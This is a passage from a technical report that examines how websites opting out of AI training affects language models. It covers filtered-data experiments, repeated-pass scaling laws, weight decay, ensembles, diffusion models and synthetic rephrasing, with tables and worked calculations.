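All three models were trained on the same amount of text, because even the smallest collection held far more than 100 billion tokens. The experiment therefore measures the effect of replacing the closed pages with other pages, not the effect of having less text. For a developer that is short of text, the corrected Chinchilla law from the first section gives a rough estimate of the effect of having less. Removing 8% of the 41 trillion tokens in that section's example raises the loss by about 0.0007, roughly a fortieth of the predicted difference between Gopher and Chinchilla.

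### The gaps that did appear

Fan and colleagues also used Pinocchio, a benchmark that sorts factual questions by type. The filtered model did noticeably worse on facts from tables, lists and databases, and on false claims written to mislead language models. The researchers suggest that structured facts are common in scientific and medical documents, and that newspaper articles help a model reject false claims. Both kinds of text often come from organisations that refuse crawlers. But the model did no worse on questions about political claims or facts that change over time, even without the news publishers' pages.

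The medical result comes from the method that needs less compute. Fan and colleagues took a filtered model already trained on 1.6 trillion tokens and trained it on 100 billion more, gradually making smaller adjustments to its parameters. They repeated this final stage with opted-out pages from one field at a time, included in the same proportion as in FineWeb-Edu.

| Pages added back | PubMedQA (medical research) | Pinocchio (health and science claims) | Reuters-QA (news) | SciQ (science) |
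|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4 | 44.5 | 65.1 | 90.0 |
| 10 news sites | 61.2 | 44.7 | 64.6 | 90.2 |
| 9 medical sites | 63.0 | 46.9 | 65.1 | 90.0 |
| 6 maths and science sites | 61.6 | 45.6 | 65.3 | 90.0 |

Medical pages raised the PubMedQA score by 1.6 points, while the other two groups of pages changed it by only 0.2. Medical pages also gave the largest gain on health and science claims. The effect is therefore likely real, but confirming it would take repeated runs.

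The nine medical sites hold about 10 billion tokens, or 0.2% of the collection, so the model read only around 220 million of them in the final stage. In a shorter version of the experiment, with a final stage of 10 billion tokens, it would have read about 22 million, and its PubMedQA score fell slightly, from 57.4 to 57.0. If the result from the longer version holds up, closed medical pages are worth far more per token than the average web page, and counting missing tokens greatly understates their loss.

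Developers may be able to recover some of this material legally. For example, BioMed Central, one of the nine sites, publishes research papers under open licences, and they are also available from PubMed Central, a public archive. Proprietary health guides such as WebMD have no such alternative source.

The flat SciQ scores are weak evidence that closed maths and science pages don't matter. SciQ mostly tests recall of textbook facts, and Fan and colleagues acknowledge that models this small can't be tested reliably on scientific reasoning.

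### Do copies carry the same facts?

Fan and colleagues attribute the small overall effect to republication. A blog that reposts a New York Times article may not have opted out itself, and many other sites report the same events. To test this explanation, they searched both versions of FineWeb-Edu for documents that share a 50-word passage with pages from three closed sites.

| Source of the passage | Matching documents, all pages | Matching documents, filtered | Share remaining |
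|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 0.354% | 0.267% | 75% |
| Medical Xpress | 0.702% | 0.637% | 91% |
| Stack Exchange | 0.539% | 0.348% | 65% |

Most of the matches survive, which fits the explanation but doesn't establish it. A 50-word match may be one quotation from a long article. The table also counts documents that contain a match, so a thousand copies of one popular article would count a thousand times even if every other article had vanished. Most of the Stack Exchange matches aren't copies of the site's answers. In one, the shared passage is from Poe's "The Raven", which an answer had quoted.

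Fan and colleagues also ran a more direct check, a quiz of 1,000 multiple-choice questions that the model DeepSeek-R1 wrote from New York Times articles. The model trained on all pages got 28.9% right, against 27.5% for the filtered model and 27.3% for the one without news sites. They interpret this as a loss of specific knowledge, but guessing would score 25%, and with 1,000 questions a 1.4-point difference could easily be chance. In the longer experiment, adding news pages back did not raise the score (30.1% with them and 30.2% without).

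These scores could mean that copies preserve the facts, or that the models are too small to learn the facts from either version. The second explanation is a serious possibility because scores on the same quiz rise with model size in the Qwen2.5 family, from 24.4% at 0.5 billion parameters to 36.4% at 7 billion. Larger models learn more of what newspapers print, so they could lose more when opted-out pages are removed.

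### Apertus, a large model that honours old refusals

The Apertus models show what a developer can achieve at a larger scale without opted-out pages. *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes two models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, both trained on 15 trillion tokens. The team checked the January 2025 robots.txt files of the million English-language domains with the most text and the million other domains with the most text. They then deleted pages dating back to 2013 from the sites that had opted out, which removed about 8% of the English text and 4% of the rest. If a site's robots.txt file was unavailable, the team treated the site's text as usable.

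Meta's Llama 3.1 models are a good comparison because they come in the same two sizes and were also trained on about 15 trillion tokens. The scores below are from straight after pretraining.

| Model | General language, average of six tests | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 65.8 | 61.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.4 | 63.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 64.0 | 60.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 64.4 | 71.9 |
| Apertus 70B | 67.5 | 65.2 |
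| Llama 3.1 70B | 67.3 | 75.9 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 67.7 | 71.9 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 69.8 | 83.3 |

Apertus nearly matches Llama at 8 billion parameters but trails it by almost 11 points on MMLU at 70 billion. This is what we would expect if opted-out pages mattered more to larger models, which have room to store what those pages contain.

A fault in training better explains at least part of the shortfall. Apertus 70B scored below its own 8B version on the ARC science questions (70.6 against 72.7) and on questions about Switzerland (60.2 against 62.1). Missing pages can't easily explain this, since the team applied the same opt-out filter to both models. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) later found in *Apertus 1.5* that doubling the 70B model's peak learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the parameters, gave better results. They concluded that the original rate had probably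 been too low. About 40% of the training text was also in languages other than English, which may have lowered Apertus's scores on English exams.

For Apertus 1.5, released in October 2026, the developers trained the smaller model on 4 trillion more tokens and the larger on 2 trillion more, under the same opt-out rule. The 8B model's average on reasoning, maths and code rose from 34.0 to 53.1. Llama 3.1 8B scored 45.5, and OLMo 3 7B, an American model with openly published training data, scored 54.8. Opt-outs were clearly not the main cause of the first version's weakness in these subjects.

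The gap has not closed at the larger size, however. After the later stages of training, Apertus 1.5 70B scores 76.5 on MMLU and Llama 3.3 70B scores 87.6, while the two projects' 8B models are less than two points apart. The projects differ in too many ways to attribute the 11-point gap to any one cause. Isolating the effect of removing opted-out pages would require training a 70-billion-parameter model twice, with and without those pages, which few organisations could afford.

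### Training only on text with an open licence

Under an opt-out rule, developers may use a page if its owner has said nothing. Xu and colleagues calculated how much this rule affects the size of MINT-1T, a large collection of web pages with images. Excluding the sites known to refuse removes about 2% of the collection. Keeping only sites whose robots.txt files were already on record would remove about 96%, mainly because nobody had recorded most sites' preferences.

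A stricter rule admits only text that is in the public domain or that its owner has licensed for anyone to use, change and share. In *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) gathered eight terabytes of such text from 30 sources, including research papers, government documents, old books and computer code. They used it to train two 7-billion-parameter models called Comma, one on 1 trillion tokens and the other on 2 trillion. The 1-trillion-token model beat older models of the same size and training compute, such as the original Llama, on more than half of the tests. It was especially good at code and academic knowledge but weaker on HellaSwag and PIQA, which cover everyday situations.

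Kandpal and colleagues point to research that links HellaSwag scores to text such as personal blogs, tutorials, and pages about hobbies and sports, all scarce in the Common Pile. When Fan and colleagues removed sites that opt out, by contrast, the share of news and science pages fell and the share of personal blogs rose. Comma therefore can't show what would happen if opt-outs kept spreading, because it was trained on little of the text that opt-outs mostly leave in place and plenty of the scientific text that they tend to remove.

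The original Llama is also a weak baseline by current standards. In *open-sci-ref-0.02*, Nezhurina, Raj and colleagues (2025) trained otherwise identical models on nine collections, at four sizes up to 1.7 billion parameters. At every size, the models trained on Comma's data or on the English part of Common Corpus, another openly licensed collection, had lower average scores than those trained on any of the six collections of ordinary web text and other material with mixed or unspecified licences.

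A third collection, MixtureVitae, did better. It combines openly licensed and government text with a large amount of instruction and reasoning material, much of it written by models. Nguyen, May and colleagues (2025) report in *MixtureVitae* that their largest model surpassed one trained on FineWeb-Edu. Nezhurina and colleagues, several of whom also worked on MixtureVitae, traced its success mostly to two of their eleven tests, MMLU and CommonsenseQA. On the other nine, FineWeb-Edu led 64% to 59%. MixtureVitae also includes rewritten web pages and some text without an explicit licence, so its results don't show how well a model trained only on openly licensed text would perform.

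The amount of openly licensed text is a harder limit. Comma's longer training run repeated some sources up to 16 times. *The German Commons* (2025) provides 154 billion tokens of openly licensed German text, less than 0.4% of the 41 trillion tokens in the first section's example. A rule that allowed only openly licensed text would therefore hold back a frontier developer far more than today's opt-outs do.

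### What a frontier model might lose

Frontier models might lose more than these experiments suggest, because they can learn rare facts that small models miss. Standard benchmarks mostly cover facts that appear on thousands of pages, so removing some of those pages does little harm. An obscure fact may appear on only one page, and SimpleQA Verified suggests that pages with such facts are opted out far more often than average.

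In another respect, the experiments probably overstate the loss. Fan and colleagues removed all text, old and new, from every site that opted out, but a frontier developer that keeps its old copies loses only about 15% of that text, by the central estimate in the third section.

The filter also reflects opt-outs only as of January 2025. The republication argument would weaken if the blogs and local papers that repeat a story also opted out. Removing 1,158 news publishers tests part of that scenario but leaves the blogs in place.

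Evidence is scarcest on recent knowledge. Reuters-QA draws on articles published after October 2021, and both versions of FineWeb-Edu include open pages from years after that. Frontier developers will increasingly have old archives but lack new text from closed sites. Nobody has yet compared a model trained under those conditions with one that has the same archives plus several years of new text from those sites.

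The best estimate of the loss in general capability is close to zero at the opt-out levels of early 2025. Forecasts for medicine should allow for a loss of about two points on specialist tests, with a wide margin of error for larger models.

### Looking facts up instead of learning them

An AI system with live search can use a page without having trained on it. When a user asks about yesterday's election, the system sends a query to a search engine, fetches some of the results and adds their text to the model's input alongside the question. The model answers from that text, but its parameters don't change, so the system has to search again the next time someone asks.

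The New York Times quiz gives a rough idea of how well retrieval can work. DeepSeek-R1 answered 91.7% of the questions correctly from memory and 99.0% when given the relevant article, which cut its errors from 83 to 10 per thousand. This is close to the best case, because Fan and colleagues supplied the right article and a real system has to find it. DeepSeek-R1 also wrote the questions, which may have made them easier for it to guess.

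Search works best for separate, recent facts, such as a score, a price or a new law, which a model trained on old archives is also most likely to lack. It can't reach pages behind a paywall or on a server that blocks it, and Gemini's search also can't reach sites that refuse training through Google's control. Some fetchers ignore robots.txt, but a developer can't count on access that a site could cut off at any time. Reputable news sites refuse AI crawlers far more often than misinformation sites do. If they keep out search crawlers as well, the pages that remain will be less reliable. The model trained on filtered data was already worse at spotting false claims in the Pinocchio test.

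Search is a poor substitute for broad specialist knowledge, because a model needs some of that knowledge to choose useful search terms. Suppose a patient describes tiredness, darkened skin and a craving for salt. A model trained on a wide range of medical text may connect these symptoms to Addison's disease, a rare failure of the adrenal glands, and search for the right test. If its training data contained little about the disease, it may search for "tiredness" instead and find advice about sleep.

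## How far can repeated training on the same text stretch a limited supply?

A developer that loses access to part of the web can train more than once on what is left. In experiments, a second pass over the same text helps almost as much as new text, and training for about four passes is only slightly worse than training on the same amount of new text. After that, the benefit of another pass depends on the size of the model, the amount of text and the training method. Further passes make a large model worse when the collection of text is small. The largest of these experiments used about a thousandth as much text as a frontier training run.

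### What a second pass is worth

The usual starting point is a formula that Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) fitted to their own training runs in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models, with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, on up to 900 billion tokens including repeats. Runs with less unique text always used a subset of the text in runs with more, so two models of the same size trained on the same number of tokens differed only in how much of their text was unique.

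To allow for repetition, Muennighoff and colleagues replaced the Chinchilla law's token count, D, with "effective data", the amount of new text that would train the model equally well:

D′ = U × (1 + R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*)))

U is the number of unique tokens, and R is the number of repeats after the first pass, so four passes mean R = 3. The constant R* sets how quickly repeated text loses value. The formula assumes that a model learns a fixed fraction of the information left in a token each time it trains on it, so each pass is worth a fixed percentage less than the one before. The formula approximates the sum of these values, which form a geometric series. The best fit was R* = 15.39, which means that each pass is worth about 6% less than the previous one.

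| Passes over the text | Equivalent passes over new text |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.97 |
| 4 | 3.73 |
| 10 | 7.8 |
| 16 | 10.6 |
| 40 | 15.2 |
| No limit | 16.4 |

Training runs also provide direct evidence about the first few passes, independent of the formula. A model with 8.7 billion parameters that made four passes over 44 billion tokens ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than one that made a single pass over 178 billion tokens. Models with 4.2 billion parameters showed no significant difference in performance on 19 language tasks up to about four passes.

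Four passes over the same text produce a slightly higher loss than training on the same amount of new text. The fitted formula puts the loss of the 8.7-billion-parameter model at about 2.2, so the 0.5% increase is about 0.011. That is roughly 40% of the difference in loss that the corrected Chinchilla law predicts between Gopher and Chinchilla, the two models compared in the first section.

The formula is much less reliable for many passes over the same text. It explains about 78% of the variation among the 182 runs used to fit it. Muennighoff and colleagues had to leave out runs in which extra passes or parameters had clearly made the model worse, because the formula can describe gains levelling off but not performance declining.

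"Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models" also tested adding computer code when text is scarce. Replacing up to half of the text with Python code didn't lower scores on language tasks, so the paper suggests doubling a text collection with code and then training on it four times, which gives eight times as many tokens as the original text. This is a good option for a small developer, but it adds little at the frontier because there is far less public code than web text.

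### If 28% of the text disappears

Suppose website owners withdraw 28% of a developer's text. This was the restricted share among C4's biggest suppliers in 2024, and is far more than the roughly 2% that a frontier developer loses in the third section's central case. The remaining text, as a fraction of the original collection, is U = 0.72.

A developer that had planned a single pass needs to bring its effective data back up to 1:

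1. 0.72 × (1 + 15.4 × (1 − e^(−R/15.4))) = 1
2. Dividing by 0.72 and subtracting 1 gives 15.4 × (1 − e^(−R/15.4)) = 0.389
3. Dividing by 15.4 gives 1 − e^(−R/15.4) = 0.0253
4. R = −15.4 × ln(0.9747) = 0.39

About 1.4 passes over the remaining text are therefore equivalent to one pass over the full text. The developer processes 0.72 × 1.394 = 1.004 times as many tokens as in that single pass, so it needs only 0.4% more compute.

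If the developer had already planned four passes, its target is the 3.73 in the table:

1. 0.72 × (1 + 15.4 × (1 − e^(−R/15.4))) = 3.73
2. 15.4 × (1 − e^(−R/15.4)) = 4.17
3. 1 − e^(−R/15.4) = 0.271
4. R = −15.4 × ln(0.729) = 4.87

Training now needs about 5.9 passes over a collection 72% the size of the original. This means processing 0.72 × 5.87 = 4.23 times the original collection instead of 4 times, which takes about 6% more compute.

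Training on the same text four times is closer to ordinary practice than it may seem. Most of FineWeb is duplicated text, so a developer that trains on it once sees the average passage about four or five times, although some passages recur far more often than others.

Both calculations treat the withdrawn pages as interchangeable with the rest, but repeating the remaining text cannot teach a model a fact that appeared only on a withdrawn page.

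### When another pass does harm

A model that trains on the same text too often begins to memorise it and gets worse at predicting text it hasn't seen. This is called overfitting. Lovelace and colleagues trained hundreds of models on FineWeb text, for up to 16 passes, and added a term for overfitting to the Chinchilla law:

L = E + A/N^α + B/(U × (1 + R))^β + P × R × N/U

The third term counts repeated tokens as if they were new, and the last term adds a penalty for repeating them. The penalty grows with the number of repeats, R, and with the number of parameters per unique token, N/U. Larger models therefore get worse after fewer repeats, because they have more capacity to memorise a small collection of text. P is a fitted constant, about 0.023 with the usual training settings.

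This simple penalty explains 95% of the variation among the runs with repeated text. The effective-data formula, refitted to the same runs, explains only 58%, and its constant R* falls from 15.4 to 7.8. A more flexible penalty with four constants explains more than 99%. In that version, each extra pass does more harm than the last.

A scaling law can fit old runs well and still lead to poor choices for new ones, so Lovelace and colleagues also tested the choices that three laws led to. For a fixed amount of text and compute, they used each law to calculate the best model size and number of passes, then trained the three resulting models. The table gives each model's size, number of passes and perplexity, a measure of prediction error (lower is better).

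| Unique tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Chinchilla law | Effective-data law | Penalty law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 million | 5 × 10¹⁸ | 280M, 12 passes: 25.31 | 500M, 7 passes: 23.91 | 700M, 5 passes: 22.90 |
| 500 million | 1 × 10¹⁹ | 390M, 8 passes: 18.95 | 550M, 6 passes: 18.65 | 700M, 5 passes: 18.48 |
| 500 million | 2 × 10¹⁹ | 700M, 10 passes: 20.44 | 950M, 7 passes: 19.34 | 2.2B, 3 passes: 17.73 |

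The model chosen using the penalty law performed best each time. The last two rows give the clearest comparison because they use the same amount of text. Doubling the compute improved the model chosen using the penalty law but made the models chosen using the other two laws worse.

The advice to train a larger model for fewer passes contradicts Muennighoff and colleagues, who recommended increasing passes faster than parameters. Lovelace and colleagues traced the disagreement to the constants for single-pass training, which Muennighoff's team had taken from the original Chinchilla experiments. Those constants explained only 71% of the variation in the team's own single-pass runs. Refitting them raised this to 99% and reversed the recommendation.

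### The cost with the penalty included

Developers can reduce overfitting with weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step and so discourages memorisation. Lovelace and colleagues found that raising it from the standard 0.1 to 1.0 cut P from 0.0231 to 0.0071, about 70%. In one test, with 500 million unique tokens and 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, the higher value lowered perplexity from 18.16 to 16.63.

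However, strong weight decay made models worse when they trained on the text only once. At a weight decay of 3.0, the penalty from repetition nearly vanished, but E, the irreducible part of the loss, rose from 1.84 to 2.79. The best setting depends on how scarce the text is, and a developer with plenty of text has no reason to change its weight decay.

With the penalty, the answer to the worked example now depends on the size of the model. Suppose the original collection has 1 billion tokens, the developer planned four passes, and 28% of the text disappears. The table shows how many passes over the remaining 720 million tokens would bring the loss back to its planned level.

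| Formula | Model size | Passes needed | Extra compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective data | Not considered | 5.9 | 6% |
| Penalty, standard weight decay | 250 million parameters | 6.6 | 19% |
| Penalty, standard weight decay | 500 million parameters | No number is enough | – |
| Penalty, strong weight decay | 500 million parameters | 6.4 | 14% |

With standard weight decay, the 500-million-parameter model's loss reaches its lowest point after about 8.6 passes, still 0.02 above the planned level, and then rises. The four-constant version of the penalty also implies that the smaller model can reach the planned level, in about 6.3 passes, but the larger one can't.

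The single-pass case barely changes. With 250 million parameters, the developer needs 1.40 passes instead of 1.39, and about 1% more compute. A developer that has used its text only once can make up for even a large withdrawal with little extra compute, while one that already repeats its text heavily may not be able to make up for it at all.

### Do larger models tolerate fewer passes?

Earlier studies disagreed about whether large models cope worse with repetition. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, explain most of the disagreement. They trained models with 23 to 361 million parameters for up to 16 passes and compared each repeated run with single-pass runs of the same size. From these they calculated the value of a repeated token directly, without fitting a formula first:

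Value = (U_eq − U) / (D − U)

U is again the number of unique tokens, D is the number of tokens processed, and U_eq is the number of new tokens that would give the same loss in one pass. Suppose a model makes two passes over 1 billion tokens and reaches the same loss as one trained once on 1.9 billion. Each repeated token is then worth, on average, (1.9 − 1) / (2 − 1) = 0.9 of a new one.

A second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 of new text at every training length they tried. The value fell with further passes, and they defined a critical number of passes at which the average repeated token is worth half a new one:

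Critical passes ≈ 2.7 × (D/N)^0.24

D/N is the number of tokens processed per parameter. The formula puts the critical point at about 5.5 passes for the usual ratio of 20, 8 passes for a ratio of 100 and a little over 10 for a ratio of 300. Developers who overtrain small models can therefore repeat their text more times. The 5.9 passes in the worked example exceed the critical point at 20 tokens per parameter but are well below it at 100.

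Within this range, the size of the model hardly affected the critical number. The effect of model size depends on whether the collection grows with the model. When Chai and Xiong kept the collection fixed, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a 127-million-parameter model to 4 for a 2-billion-parameter one, but it barely changed when they enlarged the collection in proportion to the model. A frontier developer that has run out of new text but keeps building larger models is in the first situation, so its best number of passes would fall over time.

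Their results also support the case for a penalty. About a quarter of the repeated runs that they could compare with a single pass over the same text ended with a higher loss, which means the extra training made those models worse.

How a developer arranges the repeats also matters. Going over one portion of the text several times before moving on to the next gave much worse results than spreading the repeats out. Concentrating the repeats on fewer documents also raised the loss. Muennighoff and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which repeating 0.1% of the data 100 times significantly degraded a model. A developer that has lost most medical sites should therefore be careful about training dozens of times on the few that remain.

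### Getting more from each token

Most of these experiments used training methods tuned for abundant text. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford study, examines how good a model can get with a fixed amount of text and no limit on compute. The researchers started with 200 million tokens. With the usual settings, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, even after the researchers tuned the number of passes through the text for each model.

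Much stronger weight decay fixed this. The best setting for the largest models was 3.2, about 30 times the standard value. With this change, loss fell steadily as models grew, towards an estimated limit of 3.43, compared with 3.75 for the best model trained the usual way.

Training an ensemble, a group of models whose predictions are averaged, worked better still. Each model starts from different random parameters and trains on the text in a different order, so the models learn partly different things. An ensemble of three 300-million-parameter models beat the estimated limit for a single model of any size. Ensembles of larger models lowered the estimated limit to 3.17.

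Kim and colleagues expressed these gains in terms of data by calculating how much more text the usual method would need to reach the same loss.

| Method | Equivalent increase in text |
|---|---|
| One model with 1.4 billion parameters and strong weight decay (measured) | 2.09 times |
| One model of unlimited size and strong weight decay (extrapolated) | 2.29 times |
| Five models with 1.4 billion parameters each (measured) | 3.75 times |
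| Unlimited number of models of unlimited size (extrapolated) | 5.17 times |

The paper's summary gives 5.17, but 3.75 is safer to use because the larger figure depends on two extrapolations, first to infinitely many models and then to infinitely large ones. Kim and colleagues repeated the exercise with up to 1.6 billion tokens and found similar gains, which suggests that the advantage doesn't quickly disappear with more text.

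An ensemble takes a lot of compute to run because every member has to process every request. Distillation can reduce this by having the ensemble write text, then training a single new model on a mixture of that text and the original. A 300-million-parameter model trained this way kept 83% of the benefit of an ensemble of eight. In self-distillation, where the teacher is a single model the same size as the student, the student even outperformed the teacher. Mixing in the original text was crucial, because training only on a model's own output can make the next model worse.

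At 20 tokens per parameter, the best model for 200 million tokens has 10 million parameters. Training an ensemble of five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, every one trained for 16 passes, takes about 11,000 times as much compute as training that small model once. If compute keeps growing fivefold a year, a frontier developer would wait almost six years for an increase that large. Most developers will probably adopt the stronger weight decay long before they train large ensembles.

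The methods may be more practical for specialised text. Kim and colleagues took a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and trained it further on 4 billion tokens of mathematical web text. An ensemble of eight such models averaged 40.6% on three maths tests, slightly above the 39.2% of a single model trained on the full 73 billion tokens with the original settings. Part of the gain came from using smaller batches, which raised the score of a single model trained on 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 34.5%. The result is still encouraging for a developer that can license only a small collection of text in some field.

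*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a further gain on top of strong weight decay. At each step, the model predicts the next token in an ordinary passage and also in a copy with random tokens hidden, which makes it harder to rely on memorised wording. The paper estimates that this is equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much unique text. The reduction in loss grew with model size, from 0.006 at 72 million parameters to about 0.03 at 1.4 billion.

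The same experiments expose a weakness in the Chinchilla law that bears directly on opt-outs. Because the law adds separate terms for model size and text, it predicts that losing a given amount of text raises the loss equally for every model. Xu and colleagues found that larger models lost more, and proposed a law in which the two shortages interact:

L = E + (A/N^ρ + B/U^(ρ/(1+α)))^(α/ρ)

Here ρ controls how sharply the loss shifts from being limited by the model to being limited by the text. Extra text hardly helps a small model, but the supply of text limits how well a large one can do. When fitted to runs with up to 300 million unique tokens, the law predicted the loss at 400 million with a typical error of 0.006, compared with 0.031 for the Chinchilla form. This law is another reason to expect frontier models to lose more from closed pages than the 1.5-billion-parameter models in the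 previous section did.

### The debate over diffusion models

Nearly all large language models write from left to right, but a diffusion language model learns to fill in gaps. During training, the software hides a random share of the tokens in each passage, and the model predicts them from the text on both sides. The hidden tokens change with each pass, so the same passage keeps giving the model new prediction tasks.

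*Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that diffusion models benefit from many more passes over the same text than ordinary autoregressive models do. The researchers trained 100 models of each kind on 25 to 100 million unique tokens. With 100 million tokens, ordinary models did best after about 50 passes and diffusion models after 500. The fitted R* was about 500 for diffusion models and about 15 for ordinary ones. But earlier studies cited in the paper found that diffusion models can need up to 16 times as much compute as ordinary ones to reach the same loss when all the text is new.

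*Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found a similar advantage with larger datasets. A diffusion model trained on 0.5 billion unique tokens performed about as well as an ordinary model trained on 1.5 billion. A diffusion model also overtook an ordinary one when both had 1.7 billion parameters and were trained for about 150 passes over 10 billion tokens of Python code.

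Critics of these comparisons argue that the ordinary models had too little protection against overfitting. In *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*, Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained models of about 0.6 billion parameters for 120 passes over 3 billion tokens. Besides weight decay, they tried dropout, which randomly switches off part of the network during training.

| Model | Average score on six tests |
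|---|---|
| Ordinary | 46.8% |
| Ordinary, with tokens hidden as in diffusion training | 48.0% |
| Diffusion | 48.1% |
| Ordinary, with weight decay of 0.5 | 50.0% |
| Ordinary, with 10% dropout | 51.3% |

Hiding tokens gave an ordinary model nearly all of the diffusion model's advantage, and dropout did better than either. These results conflict with those of Ni and colleagues, who had also tried adding noise to ordinary models but concluded that it couldn't close the gap.

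Xu and colleagues' later comparison supports the critics. With 100 million unique tokens and standard weight decay, they reproduced the diffusion advantage, with a loss of 3.60 for the diffusion model and 3.88 for an ordinary one. Strong weight decay lowered these losses to 3.48 and 3.42, which shows that most of the original gap came from poor settings. The ordinary model's small lead doesn't show that ordinary models are better, because the diffusion figure is an upper bound on the true loss. The question is still open for larger collections, because Ni and colleagues' programming models were trained on 100 times as much unique text.

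The outcome of this debate matters less for a forecast than it might seem, because both sides agree that hiding tokens helps when text is scarce, and developers can hide tokens while still using ordinary models. However, an R* of 500 from tests on 100 million tokens does not show that a frontier developer could train usefully on the same web pages hundreds of times.

### From a billion parameters to a trillion

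The experiments are far smaller than the training runs that forecasters care about.

| Study | Largest model trained on repeated text | Most unique text in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 8.7 billion parameters | At least 44 billion tokens |
| Lovelace and colleagues, runs used for the fit | 500 million parameters | 800 million tokens |
| Kim and colleagues, training from scratch | 1.4 billion parameters | 1.6 billion tokens |
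| Xu and colleagues | 1.4 billion parameters | 400 million tokens |
| Ni and colleagues | 8 billion parameters | 10 billion tokens, for a smaller model |

Lovelace and colleagues also trained models with about 1 billion parameters and used collections of up to 6 billion tokens, but only for a single pass. They tested the recommended settings on models with up to 5 billion parameters and 500 million unique tokens. The example in the first section has 2 trillion parameters and 41 trillion tokens, about 50,000 times as much text as the largest collection used to fit the penalty. Lovelace and colleagues say they can't confirm their constants at frontier scale.

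Suppose the developer in that example has only about 10 trillion unique tokens and makes four passes over them. The table shows how much the repetition would add to the loss when we apply the penalty.

| Version of the penalty | Standard weight decay | Strong weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| One constant | 0.014 | 0.004 |
| Four constants | 0.57 | 0.0005 |

The largest estimate is more than 1,000 times the smallest. In the original example, a bigger model and more text could reduce the loss by only about 0.047 in total. Four passes would therefore either do almost no harm or ruin the model, depending on the version and the weight decay. All four fits explain at least 95% of the variation among the repeated runs, so a forecaster can learn very little about large models from a good fit to small ones.

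Frontier models may do better than the pessimistic figures suggest. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) proves for linear regression, a much simpler kind of model, that larger datasets keep their value for more passes. Its theory may not carry over to language models, but Muennighoff and colleagues' largest models performed well with four passes. They also point to Galactica, a language model for science with up to 120 billion parameters, which kept improving through 4.25 passes. Nobody trained a matching model on new text, so Galactica shows only that repetition can still help at that size, not how much worse it is than new text.

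The design of current models may limit how much they gain from repetition. Many large models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro, are sparse, meaning they use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. Ni and colleagues trained a sparse left-to-right model with 8 billion parameters, 1 billion in use at a time, for 96 passes over 1 billion tokens. It did worse than dense left-to-right models with either 1 billion or 8 billion parameters. Ninety-six passes is an extreme test, but most of the formulas come from dense models, so forecasters can't assume they apply to sparse ones.

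Loss may also exaggerate the harm from repetition. Ni and colleagues found that a model's loss on new text can rise while its test scores hold steady or improve, partly because loss heavily penalizes overconfident wrong predictions. A forecast based on test scores could therefore be somewhat more optimistic about repetition than one based on loss.

The evidence is strongest for the small amounts of repetition that today's opt-outs would require. In the third section's central case, a developer loses 1.8% of its text. It can make up the lost quantity by repeating some of the remaining text, which takes about 0.3% more compute even if a repeated token is worth only 0.87 of a new one, the lowest value that Chai and Xiong measured for a second pass. In the high case, it loses 12% and needs about 2% more compute. These figures assume that the developer isn't already repeating its text heavily.

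Forecasters who rely on much more repetition should first check whether their estimate of the stock already includes it. Villalobos and colleagues' estimate of 300 trillion tokens already includes a factor of two to five for repetition, so adding several passes would count the same gain twice. The factor of five may also be too high. At 20 tokens per parameter, Chai and Xiong's formula implies that 5.5 passes over the same text are worth only about as much as one pass over 3.3 times as much new text. If there are 60 trillion unique usable tokens, that lowers the effective stock from 300 trillion to about 200 trillion, and training sets growing 2.4-fold a year would reach that limit about six months sooner.

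## Can synthetic data replace the closed pages?

Synthetic data (text written or rewritten by a model) can make up for a shortage of text, often better than repeating existing text can. But it can't supply a fact that appeared only on closed pages unless the model writing it had already learned that fact. None of the main experiments removed opted-out pages and then tried to replace them, so forecasters have to reason from tests of other kinds of shortage.

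Developers make synthetic data mainly by having a model rephrase existing pages, write new text from a list of topics, or solve problems whose answers a computer can check.

### Rephrasing existing pages

Maini, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *Rephrasing the Web*, set out a recipe that many later projects adapted:

1. Take passages of up to 300 tokens from a web crawl. Longer passages often lost information in the rewriting.
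2. Ask a small model to paraphrase each one, for example in the style of Wikipedia or as questions and answers.
3. Mix originals and paraphrases in equal amounts, so that the new model still learns to cope with typos and untidy formatting.
4. Train the new model on the mixture.

They tested the recipe on C4 with models of about 1.3 billion parameters. The table gives average scores in percent.

| Training text | General understanding | Specialised knowledge |
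|---|---|---|
| Half of C4 (85 billion tokens) | 47.4 | 43.1 |
| All of C4 (170 billion tokens) | 47.3 | 43.5 |
| Half of C4, plus paraphrases of it | 49.4 | 45.5 |

Paraphrasing half the pages helped more than adding the other half. Some of that gain probably came from the format, since paraphrases written as questions and answers resemble the tests. One test, TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, accounted for 0.8 of the 2.0 points gained in general understanding. Maini and colleagues suspect that the rephrasing model corrected errors, which would mean that it added some of its own knowledge to the text.

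Moonshot's experiment for *Kimi K2* is more relevant to closed pages because it tested recall of obscure facts, using SimpleQA. Moonshot trained an early version of the model on Wikipedia-style text in three ways. The model scored 23.8% after ten passes over the original text, 27.4% after ten passes over a single rephrasing, and 28.9% after one pass over ten different rephrasings. To keep the facts intact, Moonshot's software rewrote long documents in segments, with the surrounding text as context, and compared each rewrite with its source. Even so, Moonshot rephrased each large collection at most twice and named factual errors as an unsolved problem in using the method more widely.

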